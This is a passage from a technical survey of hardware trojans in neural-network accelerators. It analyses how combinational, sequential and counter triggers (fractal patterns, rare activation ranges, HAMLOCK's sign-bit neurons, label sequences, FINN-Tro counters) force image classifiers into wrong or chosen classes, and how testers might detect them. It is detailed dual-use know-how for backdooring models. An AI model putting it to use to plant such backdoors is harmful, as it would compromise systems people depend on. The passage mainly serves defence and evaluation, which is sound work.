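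Comparing the logits avoids this problem. With the wire at 1, the adders drop four of every nine products in one layout and six of every eight in the other, so the scores for almost any picture should change even if the top class stays the same. However, some accelerators output only the top class, and testing them takes many more pictures, including some of people outside the training set.

Having several unexplained pins makes testing slower but rarely impossible. Testing 12 pins one at a time takes 13 settings, including one with all of them at 0. Testing every combination takes $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ settings, a little over an hour at one per second. The tester should also set each pin before switching the chip on, because some chips read certain pins only at start-up. After releasing the pin, the tester should run the images again in case it has set a latch. An undocumented pin may be an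 output, so driving it through a resistor is safer.

The buyer also needs to trust the testers. Trust-Hub points out that an adversary at the testing stage can manipulate the tests to hide a trojan, and leaving out one pin would be enough to hide this one.

### Pins with a second function

An attacker can avoid adding a pin by giving a documented one a second, undocumented function. The port list then matches the specification, and only a test or trace of the pin's full behaviour can reveal the second function.

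Many chips have a test port that follows a standard called JTAG, through which a tester sends instructions one bit at a time. Manufacturers keep some of these instructions private. ASSET InterTech, a company that works on JTAG testing, warns that the file describing a chip's test port does not always list them, so a chip can match its documentation and still have hidden functions.

If an instruction is eight bits long, a tester can send all 256 values and run the known images after each. But if the hidden function also requires a 64-bit password, trying every password at a million per second would take more than half a million years. The wire that drives the payload still has only two states, but the tester can no longer set it from outside. The circuit that receives and checks the password has memory, so the trojan as a whole has a sequential trigger. Inspecting the netlist then becomes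 a better approach than testing.

Finding an undocumented function does not prove malice. *Security, Reliability and Backdoors (2014)*, a talk at the University of Cambridge, includes the question "Trojan, Backdoor or Feature?" and defines a backdoor as an undocumented way to get access. A private instruction that reads out memory may be left over from the manufacturer's own testing. It is harder to think of an innocent reason for a function that makes a neural network classify aeroplanes as automobiles.

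The wrong-key attack on a locked chip also uses an external setting with a legitimate purpose. It acts through a single neuron, which Xu and colleagues, who devised the attack, expect to have limited influence in deeper networks. *Hu-Fu*'s wire acts on weights throughout the network, so extra depth would not weaken it in the same way.

### Wires inside a larger chip

An accelerator is often one block on a chip that also contains a processor and memory. The block's extra port then connects to another block, and the package has no extra pin. An inspector can't find the port by comparing the package with its data sheet, and has to compare the accelerator block's ports with that block's specification.

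If the wire comes from a control register, which software can write to, a program can set the wire without anyone touching the device. An attacker who can run such a program remotely avoids the main disadvantage of a bit trigger, the need for physical access. Beaumont and colleagues describe the general case, in which software is written to work with a trojan.

A tester can use the same route. Suppose the accelerator has 1,000 control registers of 32 bits each. Setting each of the 32,000 bits in turn and running one image per setting takes 32 seconds at 1,000 images a second, plus time to reset the chip whenever a setting stops it working. The tester must include addresses and bits that the manual omits or calls "reserved". If the wire comes from a block that software cannot control, only someone with the netlist can trace it or set it in simulation. A buyer who has only the finished chip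 may be unable to do either.

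## Combinational triggers that respond to a single input

Anyone who can show the right picture to the chip's camera can activate a combinational trigger without touching the chip. The attacker has to find a trigger condition that this picture meets reliably, even when the image is blurred or the camera is tilted, and that ordinary pictures almost never meet.

### Comparing bits with stored values

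The simplest circuit of this kind compares chosen bits with values fixed in its wiring. If it looks for the four bits 1010, its output is

$$T = b_3 \land \lnot b_2 \land b_1 \land \lnot b_0,$$

where $\land$ means "and" and $\lnot$ means "not". A NOT gate inverts each bit that should be 0, and AND gates then check that every result is 1. A comparator for $q$ bits needs at most $q$ NOT gates and $q-1$ AND gates with two inputs each.

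Suppose that each of the $q$ bits is 1 for half of all images and that the bits are independent. The firing probability is then

$$p = 2^{-q},$$

and the chance that the trigger fires at least once during $N$ independent test images is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

| Bits compared | Chance of firing on one image | Chance of at least one firing in 10,000 images | Images needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
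| 8 | 1 in 256 | nearly 100% | about 770 |
| 16 | 1 in 65,536 | 14% | about 196,000 |
| 24 | 1 in 16.8 million | 0.06% | about 50 million |
| 32 | 1 in 4.3 billion | 0.0002% | about 12.9 billion |

At 1,000 images a second, a tester would need 149 days to reach the 95% chance with the 32-bit comparator. Going from 16 bits to 32 doubles the number of gates but multiplies the tester's work by 65,536.

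### Why real activations break the formula

Activations are neither independent nor evenly distributed. Many networks replace negative sums with zero, so a large share of their activations are exactly zero. Neurons that look at neighbouring parts of an image also tend to respond to the same edges and colours. For two conditions $A$ and $B$, the correct formula is

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A),$$

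where $P(B \mid A)$ is the chance of $B$ among the images that already meet $A$.

A trigger could read two eight-bit activations and fire when both are zero. If the first is zero for 60% of images, and the second is zero for 90% of those, the trigger fires on 54% of images rather than the one in 65,536 given by $2^{-q}$, and an ordinary accuracy test would expose it at once.

The formula can also overestimate how often a trigger fires. Suppose one neuron detects a dark-to-light edge, and another has exactly opposite weights and detects a light-to-dark edge in the same place. If the first neuron's sum is 5, the second's is −5, so they can't both have positive activations. If they were independent and each positive for half of images, both would be positive for a quarter of images. A trigger that requires both to be positive never fires, so even the attacker can't activate it.

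High-order bits cause similar errors. If a 16-bit activation rarely exceeds 255, its top eight bits are nearly always 0. Requiring 0s in those positions makes a trigger almost no rarer, while requiring a 1 there means it will hardly ever fire.

The attacker therefore has to measure $p$ on sample images. If a trigger does not fire on any of $n$ independent images, $p$ is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. An attacker who sees no firing in 100 images can conclude only that the trigger fires on less than about 3% of images. Likewise, a buyer who sees no firing in 10,000 images can rule out only triggers that fire on more than about 0.03% of similar images. Ten thousand frames from one drive along a street give a much weaker bound, because many of them are nearly identical.

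### Image data in memory traffic

A trigger can check the input image before the network processes it. In their paper on the HAMLOCK attack, Amgain and colleagues describe an earlier trojan by Ye and colleagues that checks 72 bits from a 3×3-pixel window for an exact match. If the bits were random, about one ordinary image in $5\times10^{21}$ would match. However, if camera noise flips each bit with a probability of 1%, the attacker's own image matches only 48% of the time.

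*Memory Trojan Attack on Neural Network Accelerators* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2019) presented a more tolerant trigger. It responds to a fractal, such as the Sierpinski carpet, which is a figure that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The attacker supplies only the memory controller and knows nothing about the network.

The trojan must first locate the input image in the data read from memory. *Practical Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Memory Trojaning* (Hu, Zhao et al., 2020) found that the image made up less than 1% of this data in every network examined. The rest was weights and intermediate results. The last layer of a typical classifier reads many weights and writes few results, whereas the first layer reads far less for each result it writes. When reads per write fall by a factor of more than 2,000 from one layer to the next, the trojan treats this as the end of one inference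 and the next data as a new image.

The circuit then looks for repeated patches. Each memory request delivers a patch of eight by eight pixels, which the circuit reduces to black and white. The first patch with roughly the right share of black pixels becomes the reference. The circuit compares this reference with later patches that have a similar share of black pixels, and counts a patch as a match if more than 57 of its 64 pixels agree. The trojan fires when the number of matches passes a threshold. Both the reference and the count come from the current image, so the trigger is combinational when time is counted in inferences.

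The first image after a restart may be an exception. The trojan finds each image by detecting the end of the previous inference, so it probably misses that one. A tester who resets the chip before every image might then never trigger the trojan, even with the attacker's fractal.

In the 2019 tests, the trigger fired every time despite blur, scaling, random cropping and rotation by up to five degrees. Hu and colleagues later tried larger changes to a fractal of 900 by 900 pixels:

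| Change to the trigger image | How often the trojan fired |
|---|---|
| Cropped to 800 by 800 | about 100% |
| Cropped to 256 by 256 | about 89% |
| Shrunk to 300 by 300, then cropped to 256 by 256 | about 95% |
| Rotated by up to 20 degrees | 100% |
| Rotated by up to 40 degrees | 97.3% |
| Noise with a radius of up to 5 | almost 100% |
| Cropped to 256 by 256, rotated by up to 40 degrees and blurred | 91% |

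Tolerance also increases the risk of firing by accident. The trigger fired on about 0.02% of the 1,281,167 photographs in ImageNet, a large standard collection, or roughly 256 pictures. (The text of the 2019 paper gives 0.2%, but its table and the later paper give 0.02%.) It did not fire on any of the 60,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, but each has room for only 16 patches per colour, so there are few chances for an accidental match.

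At a rate of 0.02%, a test with 10,000 ImageNet photographs has an 86% chance of firing the trojan at least once. To lower the rate, Hu and colleagues added a second stored share of black, with its own reference patch, and required both checks to succeed. They expected this to square the rate, giving one firing in 25 million, but the checks may not be independent because both read the same picture. The trigger fired on none of the 1.28 million ImageNet pictures, which shows only that the rate is below about 2.3 in a million.

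Photographs are a poor way to test for this trigger because they contain little exact repetition. A chequerboard or a sheet of regular dots would produce many similar patches, and it might activate the trojan if its share of black were close to the stored value. Someone who suspects this type of trigger could quickly try a few hundred artificial patterns with different shares of black.

The 2019 circuit takes up 0.088% of the memory controller's area. The percentage would be lower if both were sized for the same manufacturing process, because Zhao and colleagues designed the trojan for a 28-nanometre process but estimated the controller's size for a 22-nanometre one, in which circuits are smaller. The trigger accounts for nearly all of the added area, since the payload that sets random intermediate results to zero adds only a gate at each output. A second payload, which inserts a stored image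 patch to steer the network towards a chosen class, raises the total to 0.24%. Hu and colleagues emulated the trigger and the payloads in software, and the area figures come from design tools, so neither paper shows the trojan working in a real memory controller.

### Rare values in one layer

*A Stealthy Hardware Trojan Exploiting the Architectural Vulnerability of Deep Learning Architectures* (Odetola, Mohammed and Hasan, 2019) points out that a trigger that needs a special image can't fire if nobody shows the chip that image. It proposes the Input Interception Attack, which uses a trigger that ordinary images fire by chance. The attacker is a contractor who puts a customer's trained network onto an FPGA and receives 100 images to check the work.

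The contractor runs these images and records the values in one of the later layers. The trigger looks for a range that those values seldom enter, between three and four standard deviations from their average. In one layer, the range from 1,833 to 1,943 qualified. If $h_i$ are the layer's values and $a$ and $b$ the ends of the range, the condition is

$$T = 1 \quad\text{if } a \le h_i \le b \text{ for at least one } i.$$

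This trigger joins its conditions with OR, so each added value makes it more likely to fire, unlike a comparator that uses AND, where each added bit makes firing rarer.

In *FeSHI*, Odetola, Khalid and colleagues (2021) compared three versions of this trigger on a layer of 3,456 values arranged in six channels. One reads the whole layer, one reads a single channel of 576 values, and one reads a single value. Versions that read more values are more likely to fire and need more circuitry.

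If the values were independent and normally distributed, any given value would be more than three standard deviations above the average for 0.135% of images. At least one of 576 values would be that high for 54% of images, and at least one of 3,456 for 99%. For the whole-layer version to trigger on fewer than 10% of images, the limit that *FeSHI* sets, the range would have to start about four standard deviations above the average.

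Real values also differ from this model because high values tend to occur together, for instance in a bright picture. Fewer images therefore contain at least one high value, so an OR condition fires less often than the calculation predicts. The same correlation would make an AND condition fire more often.

The normal distribution is an approximation. *FeSHI* justifies it with a theorem about sums of independent normal variables, which does not cover the products of trained weights and image data that a neuron adds up. The paper's histograms do look roughly normal, but a good fit near the average is weak evidence of a good fit at the rare values that fire the trigger. On the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, limits estimated from 100 to 500 images differed by up to 4.5% from those for 1,000 images. Under a normal distribution, raising a limit of three standard deviations by 4.5% would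 reduce the firing rate by about a third.

In the 2019 experiment, the trigger fired on 20 of 1,000 images (2%). The trojan increased the number of lookup tables, the small blocks from which an FPGA builds its logic, by 0.9% in an accelerator for MNIST and by about 2% in one for CIFAR-10. It increased the time to produce each answer by less than 0.03%.

A trojan with a 2% firing rate fires too often to escape an ordinary test. A buyer has a 95% chance of firing it at least once in about 150 images, and a test with 10,000 images would fire it about 200 times. If nearly every firing produced a wrong answer, accuracy would fall by almost two percentage points, and a buyer who knew the network's normal score could easily notice the drop.

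Finding the cause would be harder, because the payload acts one image late. When an image meets the condition, the chip classifies it correctly, then processes a stored image in place of the next one. The error disappears if the tester reruns the misclassified image on its own, and it may never appear if the tester resets the chip before every image. Rerunning the whole set in the same order reproduces the errors, and the image just before each error fired the trigger.

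Odetola and colleagues suggested two defences in 2019. One was to give the contractor randomly scaled images, so that the measured range would be wrong for real ones. The other was to divide the layers among unrelated contractors, so that none would know the whole network. *FeSHI* describes an attack against the second defence. The contractor in this attack receives only some middle layers, with sample inputs and outputs to check them, but can still measure which values are rare. The trojan increased lookup table use by up to 2% on an FPGA board.

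*FeSHI* also includes a version that switches between five rare ranges. A number generator, seeded with the value at one fixed position in the data, chooses the range for each image. The choice looks random to a tester, but on this description the same image always selects the same range. An image that fired the trigger once should therefore fire it again, so the trigger is still combinational.

### All the values of a layer

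Clements and Lao wanted the opposite of a chance firing. Their trojan responds to one chosen input, which can be a random pattern or a picture very similar to ordinary ones. The attacker works out the activations that this input produces in one layer, and the trigger fires when the layer's actual values closely resemble them. With $h_i$ for the actual values, $\tilde h_i$ for the stored ones and $\varepsilon$ for a permitted difference, the condition can be written as

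$$T = 1 \quad\text{if } |h_i - \tilde h_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every } i.$$

The payload then changes a few neurons in the next layer, by just enough to alter the network's answer.

These changes can be very small. In a seven-layer network for MNIST, changing 0.03% of the neurons in the fifth layer, about two of 5,880, was enough on average to make the network misclassify a chosen picture. In the second layer of a CIFAR-10 network, forcing a picture that resembled ordinary ones into a particular class took changes to 0.53% of the neurons, or about 266. Across all the experiments, 95% to 100% of the chosen inputs gave the intended result.

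The answers on the test images did not change in any experiment. This is a weak result, because a trigger that requires a close match with thousands of stored values will hardly ever respond to a different picture. Making it fire when the attacker wants is harder. Two photographs of the same object differ slightly in every pixel, so $\varepsilon$ has to be large enough to allow for noise. Clements and Lao did not measure how often the trigger would fire on ordinary pictures with such an $\varepsilon$.

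They also gave no gate counts. They ran the networks in TensorFlow on graphics processors, and their figures for changed neurons describe only the payload. HAMLOCK's comparison with earlier work misleadingly presents 0.03% as the share of neurons that the trigger checks.

By a rough estimate, the trigger could be much larger than the payload, which alters two neurons. The fifth layer of the MNIST network receives 3,920 values, each the largest of four outputs from the fourth layer. At eight bits per value, an exact comparison involves 31,360 bits and almost as many AND gates. If the trigger allows a difference of $\varepsilon$, it must compare each value with a lower and an upper bound, which takes about 16 gates per value, or roughly 60,000 in total.

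An accelerator that processes the values one at a time could use a single comparator for all of them. The trojan would then need memory for 3,920 values, and a large block of unexplained memory is also easy for an inspector to find.

A trigger could use less hardware by comparing only a few of the values. If activation bits were independent and evenly distributed, comparing 32 of them would reduce the chance of an accidental firing to one in 4.3 billion, but they are not. The attacker would have to find values that are rare in combination and stable under noise, and would need many sample images to check them. In Clements and Lao's scenario, the attacker has neither the training data nor the test data.

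### A few bits of a few activations

HAMLOCK avoids the large comparator by having the network recognize the trigger pattern. The attacker changes the weights so that one to three neurons respond strongly to a small square in the image, and the chip needs to check only those neurons.

HAMLOCK's networks use 32-bit numbers, with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (the number's approximate size as a power of two) and 23 for the remaining digits. The one-neuron version uses a neuron in the first layer that takes input only from the place where the square appears. The neuron's sum is positive only if the square is there, so the trigger can check just the sign bit. It must read this bit before the network replaces negative numbers with zero.

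An inspector who examines the neurons of the first layer one by one might notice a neuron like this, as Amgain and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore designed a second version with three neurons in three randomly chosen layers. Its trigger compares the exponents $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$ with stored thresholds:

$$T = (e_1 > \theta_1) \land (e_2 > \theta_2) \land (e_3 > \theta_3).$$

This takes 24 bits, compared with an estimated 31,360 for a whole layer. If the condition holds, the payload raises the score of the attacker's class above all the others.

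The formula $2^{-q}$ does not apply here because the attacker has chosen weights that keep the bit from changing unless the square is present. A trigger that reads one evenly distributed bit would fire on half of all images. Amgain and colleagues do not report the firing probability, but adding the trojan changed accuracy on ordinary images by at most about a tenth of a percentage point, which suggests that the trigger fired on no more than about one in a thousand of them.

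The trigger fires rarely because of the network's weights, so different weights could make it fire more often. If a buyer loads another network onto the chip, the neuron that the trigger reads might be positive for many ordinary pictures, and the chip would then repeatedly output the attacker's class. Amgain and colleagues did not evaluate this defence, which would not work on a chip with permanently wired weights.

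Tests of the attack covered seven combinations of network and image dataset, using MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a set of German traffic signs. The one-neuron version put 100% of marked pictures in the attacker's class in all seven combinations, and the three-neuron version put 93.0% to 100% there. Without the trojan, the altered networks put at most 0.6% of marked pictures in that class.

The new weights made the networks slightly less accurate on ordinary pictures. The largest loss was on ImageNet, where one network's accuracy fell from 71.6% to 68.8%. A customer who trained the network and knows its original accuracy could notice a loss of that size. Retraining the altered network did not remove the attack, even when it included some marked pictures. The one-neuron version of the attack still succeeded every time, and the three-neuron version at least 89.5% of the time.

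Amgain and colleagues give the cost of the circuitry as low as 0.01%. The trojan has the same size in every accelerator, however, so the percentage depends mainly on how large the accelerator is:

| Accelerator for | Added area, one neuron | Added area, three neurons | Added power, one neuron | Added power, three neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.08% | 0.10% | 1.14% | 3.39% |
| LeNet | 0.05% | 0.06% | 0.02% | 0.05% |
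| ResNet-18 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.01% |

The VGG-16 accelerator is very compact and uses only 0.70 milliwatts, so the three-neuron trojan's 0.024 milliwatts amounts to 3.39% of its power. The ResNet-18 accelerator uses 186.70 milliwatts, and the same trojan's power is a tiny fraction of that. The attack is meant for small, low-power chips, so the VGG-16 figure is at least as relevant as the much lower one in the paper's abstract.

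Amgain and colleagues also call the trojan "undetectable" in their abstract, but they state that they ran no hardware tests because they considered them impractical. They argue that no tester could try enough inputs to produce the rare internal state that fires the trigger, and that normal differences between chips would hide the small amount of extra power the trojan uses.

The argument about inputs is convincing if a buyer can only test the chip with images. It is weaker if an engineer has the netlist and can target tests at rare signals inside the circuit or set the sign bit directly in simulation. The argument about power is based on the trojan's size, since no measurements were taken on a chip.

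Amgain and colleagues tested HAMLOCK with a range of methods for finding model backdoors. Methods that examine the weights found nothing, as expected, because the weights alone cause no wrong answers. Two methods that use only inputs and answers did no better than guessing, even with the trojan active. But these two also failed in nearly every test on an ordinary model backdoor used for comparison, so their failure on HAMLOCK is little evidence of how well the hardware is hidden.

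The circuit can also combine several patterns. In a preliminary experiment, a square in the bottom left corner activated one neuron and a square in the bottom right activated another. With an AND gate, neither square had any effect alone, but the two together succeeded every time. With an OR gate, either square was enough. These triggers added about 0.06% to the area.

Amgain and colleagues also describe sequential and temporal triggers. A sequential trigger would wait for different patterns in a fixed order, and a temporal trigger would count inferences or elapsed time, so that a car might fail only after a certain mileage. They say both would need very little circuitry, but they report results only for the AND and OR versions.

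## Sequential triggers that need a series of inputs

A sequential trigger can respond to a series of inputs that are each ordinary on their own. For example, a circuit with a few bits of memory can fire when photographs of a cat, a ship and a horse arrive in that order. The circuit only has to record how much of the series has arrived, not the photographs themselves.

Some sequential triggers respond to an ordered series of particular inputs, and others to a count of inferences or clock cycles. A mixed trigger uses both, for instance by starting a count once the series is complete.

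### A state machine for A, B and C

Suppose a trigger should fire when input A arrives, then B, then C. A finite-state machine for this needs four states, which two flip-flops can hold:

- **Start:** no part of the series has arrived.
- **One:** A has arrived.
- **Two:** A and then B have arrived.
- **Fired:** the series is complete, and the trigger's output is 1.

If other inputs may come in between, the machine moves from Start to One on A, from One to Two on B, and from Two to Fired on C. Any other input leaves the state unchanged. If the three must follow one another directly, a wrong input undoes the progress:

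| Present state | Next input is A | Next input is B | Next input is C | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | One | Start | Start | Start |
| One | One | Two | Start | Start |
| Two | One | Start | Fired | Start |

The machine stays in One after a second A because that A may be the real beginning of the series. With the inputs A, A, B, C, the last three form the correct series, and a machine that went back to Start on the second A would miss it.

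The machine can return from Fired to Start after one inference, so the payload affects a single image. It can also stay in Fired, like a latch, so the payload affects every later image.

The direct version is hard to use through a camera. Holding up a card for a second produces about 30 frames, and the frames in which one card replaces another may match neither A nor B. One such frame sends the machine back to Start. The direct version therefore suits an attacker who can send image files one at a time. The version with gaps works with a camera, but it fires by accident much sooner.

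### How long an accidental firing takes

Let A, B and C each have a probability of $p = 1/256$ per input. They could be three different values of the same eight bits. If the inputs are independent and gaps are allowed, the machine needs 256 inputs on average for each step:

$$E = \frac1p+\frac1p+\frac1p = 768.$$

If the events must follow one another directly, any three successive inputs are A, B and C with probability $p^3$, so the series turns up once in $1/p^3$ inputs on average. Two occurrences cannot overlap, because the three events are different. The average wait for the first one is therefore the same:

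$$E = \frac{1}{p^3} = 256^3 = 16{,}777{,}216.$$

A compromise is a state machine that returns to Start if the next event does not arrive within ten inputs. It needs a few more flip-flops to count the inputs.

| Rule | Average wait | Chance of firing in 10,000 images | Images needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps of any length | 768 | nearly 100% | about 1,600 |
| Next event within ten inputs | about 180,000 | 5% | about 540,000 |
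| Direct succession | 16,777,216 | 0.06% | about 50 million |

A trigger that remembers earlier inputs is not necessarily rare. If the three-event trigger allows gaps of any length between events, it takes only three times as long to fire as a comparator for one eight-bit value, and an ordinary accuracy test would fire it. Requiring the same three events in direct succession makes the trigger as rare as a match on a 24-bit comparator.

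These figures assume that each input is independent of the one before. Successive video frames are not independent, so a series of three unrelated pictures may never occur in video, while a series that matches a common change of scene may occur often. The order of the test images also matters. Testing the same 10,000 pictures again in the same order adds almost no new series of three, but shuffling them before each test produces a new set.

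### A trigger that reads the order of labels

*Sequence Triggered Hardware Trojan in Neural Network Accelerator* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2020) presents the best-known ordered trigger for a neural network chip. In their survey, Xu, Arafin and Qu describe the trigger as "a particular order of labels" and say that a multiplexer then changes the output, but they do not report the circuit's size or the attack's success rate.

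A chip receives pictures without labels, so a circuit of this kind would presumably read the network's output classes. It would need very few wires, since four bits can number ten classes. The network would also do the difficult part of the recognition, so any clear photograph of a cat would count as a cat.

A single label is far too common to serve as a trigger, so the series has to be long. If ten classes are equally frequent, a given series of six different labels appears by chance about once in a million images, so a test with 10,000 images has about a 1% chance of firing the trigger. If other labels can come in between, the same six labels appear in order within only 60 images on average.

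The attacker also depends on the network's accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network in the FINN experiments classifies 84.19% of pictures correctly, so six pictures chosen at random would all get the right label about 36% of the time. An attacker who can test pictures beforehand would choose ones that the network classifies reliably.

A buyer can easily make this trigger harder to find without meaning to, by testing images one class at a time. If the test runs all the aeroplanes first, then all the automobiles and so on, the label rarely changes except when the network makes a mistake, so a series of six different labels is much less likely than in a shuffled test.

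Xu, Arafin and Qu reviewed countermeasures and found only one, the analysis of input features, that seemed likely to help against hardware trojans, but they say it does not apply to this trojan. That makes sense if the method looks for something odd in each picture, because every picture in the series can be normal.

Sequential triggers also work in software. *Stealthy and Flexible Trojan in Deep Learning Framework* describes an attack that hijacks the built-in functions of the software that runs a network and is triggered by a specific sequence of sets of clean images. The attack changes neither the weights nor the network's answer to a single clean image. This complicates the comparison with a trusted chip, since wrong answers on both chips may come from the software instead of the weights. The trusted chip should therefore run a separate, trusted copy of the software.

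### Counting inferences or clock cycles

A counter ignores what the inputs contain. Let $m_n$ be the number of inferences since the count began, including the present one. The trigger is then

$$T_n = 1 \quad\text{if } m_n = N.$$

A counter trigger never fires before inference $N$ and always fires at $N$. According to the survey *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (2025), functional testing is unlikely to find triggers designed to have a low chance of firing accidentally. This fits triggers that need a long ordered series of inputs well, but a counter doesn't fire by chance. A test with $n$ images and no reset fires every counter with $N \le n$ and none with a larger $N$. Ten thousand correct answers in a row therefore rule out a payload that visibly changes the answer at inference 10,000, but not one that does so at inference 10,001.

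Counters need little circuitry. Twenty flip-flops are enough for a million inferences, and each additional one doubles the longest possible wait.

A clock-cycle counter advances even when no images arrive, as long as the clock is running. It needs more flip-flops than an image counter for the same delay. At 100 million cycles a second, a 32-bit counter runs through all its values in 43 seconds, and a 50-bit counter in 130 days.

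The attacker gives up control in exchange for this simplicity, because a counter fires regardless of who is in front of the camera. Every chip made from the same design also fails after the same number of images or the same running time. Investigators who compare several failed devices could notice that pattern. Failures triggered by a picture held up to one camera would not show it.

### Triggers that combine a series with a count

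A trigger can count how often an event occurs. If event A appears on average in one of 256 images and the trigger fires at the thousandth A, the average wait is 256,000 images. The wait varies little because early and late arrivals largely cancel out. About 95% of the time, the trigger fires between image 240,000 and image 272,000, so it behaves like a slightly inaccurate counter of inferences. A short test has almost no chance of firing it, even though A is common.

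A trigger can also require a specific input sequence followed by a preset number of clock cycles. Chen, Huang and colleagues used this design in *Hardware Trojan Design and Detection with Formal Verification to Deep Neural Network*, and the trigger did not fire during seven days of simulation with randomly chosen images.

Because of the delay, a tester who happens to supply the right series still sees correct answers and has no reason to keep running the chip. If wrong answers appear 10,000 images later, rerunning the last few images will not reproduce them. The tester would have to replay every input since the last reset.

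### What a reset does

A reset between test images makes each result easier to reproduce, but it also erases the memory that a sequential trigger needs:

| Trigger | Reset before every image | One run without a reset |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered series of two or more images | Never fires | Fires if the series occurs |
| Count of $N$ inferences, $N \ge 2$ | Never fires | Fires at image $N$ |
| Count of $N$ clock cycles | Fires only if the chip runs for $N$ cycles between resets | Fires after $N$ cycles |
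| Series of images, then a count | Never fires | Fires if the series occurs and the run continues long enough |

The trojan that Odetola and colleagues proposed in 2019 is a boundary case. It does not need a particular series of inputs, but its payload acts one image late, so it must store at least one bit between the two images.

An ordinary image classifier's output should not depend on earlier images, so testers can use resets to check directly for memory. They run a set of images with a reset before each one, then run the same set without resets and compare the scores. Any difference shows that something has carried over from earlier images. The comparison misses a trigger that does not fire during the run without resets, and it does not suit speech or video networks that are meant to remember earlier inputs.

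A chip's reset signal clears a trojan's flip-flops only if they are connected to it, and the trojan's designer can leave them unconnected. Switching off the power clears them more thoroughly. In a chip with a fixed circuit, however, a flip-flop without a reset may start at either 0 or 1, so leaving out the reset also makes the trojan's counter less predictable for the attacker.

A trojan in a spiking neural network can hold its memory for longer than the network does. Neurons in these networks send brief pulses, called spikes, and each neuron's stored potential changes as spikes arrive. In *Input-Triggered Hardware Trojan Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (Raptis et al., 2025), the trigger fires when one chosen neuron produces the pattern 1010101010, at one bit per millisecond. Raptis and colleagues used an optimisation method to find a 15-frame, 15-millisecond input that makes the neuron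 produce this pattern. Once the trigger fires, the payload makes the neuron spike permanently, and the extra spikes spread to the output layer.

In the demonstration, Raptis and colleagues first applied a normal sample and then a blank input, which reset the potentials of all the neurons. They then applied the trigger input, let the network rest again and repeated the sample, which the network now misclassified. The second rest reset the neurons but did not undo the trojan's effect, so a tester who uses blank inputs to separate tests could carry the fault into every later test.

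This trigger needs memory from one millisecond to the next, but a single 15-millisecond recording can fire it, so a full reset before each recording would not stop it. A neuron that spiked at random in half of all milliseconds would produce the pattern after 1.4 seconds on average. The trigger can stay hidden only if ordinary inputs rarely make the chosen neuron produce this alternating pattern.

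Frequent resets could protect a device in service. A counter set to a million inferences takes more than nine hours at 30 images a second, so it never fires in a device that loses power every eight hours, unless the trojan can save its count in permanent memory. The same schedule would not stop a counter set to 1,000. Resetting before every image would stop both, but it would slow down an accelerator whose layers work on several images at once.

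### FINN-Tro's counters on an FPGA board

Ahmed and colleagues tested counters in working hardware. Their FINN-Tro trojan counts inferences whatever the images contain, and they leave triggers that depend on the input to future work. In periodic mode, the payload acts on every $N$-th inference, and the count then restarts. In persistent mode, the payload acts on inference $N$, and a latch keeps it active from then on.

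Ahmed and colleagues combined the two modes with three payloads, which raise the score of class 3, lower it, or swap the scores of two classes. They set $N$ to 5 and used 255 as the amount added or subtracted. All six versions ran on a PYNQ-Z1, a small FPGA board, with one network for MNIST digits and one for CIFAR-10.

The persistent results make it possible to predict the periodic ones. If every fifth image is typical of the whole set, the accuracy in periodic mode should be

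$$A_{\text{periodic}} = \tfrac45 A_{\text{clean}} + \tfrac15 A_{\text{persistent}}.$$

With the raised score on MNIST, this gives $0.8 \times 92.96 + 0.2 \times 10.12 = 76.39\%$. The board achieved 76.20%.

| Network and payload | Clean | Persistent | Periodic, predicted | Periodic, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, raise class 3 | 92.96% | 10.12% | 76.39% | 76.20% |
| MNIST, swap | 92.96% | 74.74% | 89.32% | 89.67% |
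| MNIST, lower class 3 | 92.96% | 84.33% | 91.23% | 91.43% |
| CIFAR-10, raise class 3 | 84.19% | 10.00% | 69.35% | 69.80% |
| CIFAR-10, swap | 84.19% | 68.97% | 81.15% | 81.38% |
| CIFAR-10, lower class 3 | 84.19% | 78.84% | 83.12% | 83.29% |

All six predictions are within half a percentage point. The remaining differences could come from which pictures happened to fall in every fifth place.

Raising the score of class 3 makes the network assign every image to that class, so about a tenth of its answers are still correct. Swapping two scores makes the network misclassify images from two of the ten classes, which removes roughly a fifth of the correct answers. Lowering the score of class 3 on CIFAR-10, the cat class, reduces accuracy by only 5.35 points. The network probably misclassified many cats already, and some images it had mistaken for cats are now classified correctly.

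An ordinary accuracy test would expose most of these versions immediately. However, the loss in periodic mode shrinks as $N$ grows:

$$A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{periodic}} = \frac{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{persistent}}}{N}.$$

With $N = 1{,}000$, even the most damaging payload would reduce MNIST accuracy by only 0.08 percentage points. Ahmed and colleagues mention increasing $N$ to keep the loss within a buyer's tolerance, but they did not test a larger value.

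FINN's single-input check missed the trojan because the count never got beyond one. Five inputs in a row without a reset would have triggered the payload. The experiment is therefore good evidence of a gap in FINN's check, but weaker evidence that a counter can go undetected in a more careful test.

### What the counter adds to the circuit

The trojan added up to 6.71% more lookup tables and 7.49% more flip-flops to the smaller MNIST design, and up to 2.50% and 3.98% more, respectively, to the CIFAR-10 design.

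The trigger accounts for very little of the added hardware, since counting to five takes three flip-flops and the trojans added between 686 and 1,498. Most of the rest probably belong to the circuitry that buffers the ten scores for the payload to alter, so an inspector is more likely to notice the buffer than the counter. In five of the six pairs, the persistent version has exactly two more flip-flops than the periodic one, which suggests that the latch adds very little hardware.

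Power figures are less useful for finding this trojan because its own consumption is too small to stand out. The reported power of every version is within 11 milliwatts of the clean design's roughly two watts, and ten of the twelve versions are lower. Extra circuitry does not normally save power, so the differences probably come from how the design tools arranged each version.

Throughput fell by at most 1.5% on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, one periodic version processed 3.5% fewer images per second, which adds about 0.05 milliseconds to a batch of 1,000 images. A buyer would need the clean design's timing to recognise the slowdown.

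### A million images on the board and in simulation

The CIFAR-10 accelerator processes 1,995 images a second with a clock of 100 MHz, or 100 million cycles a second. One image therefore takes about 50,000 cycles. A counter set to a million inferences fires on the board after

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{1{,}995} \approx 501 \text{ seconds},$$

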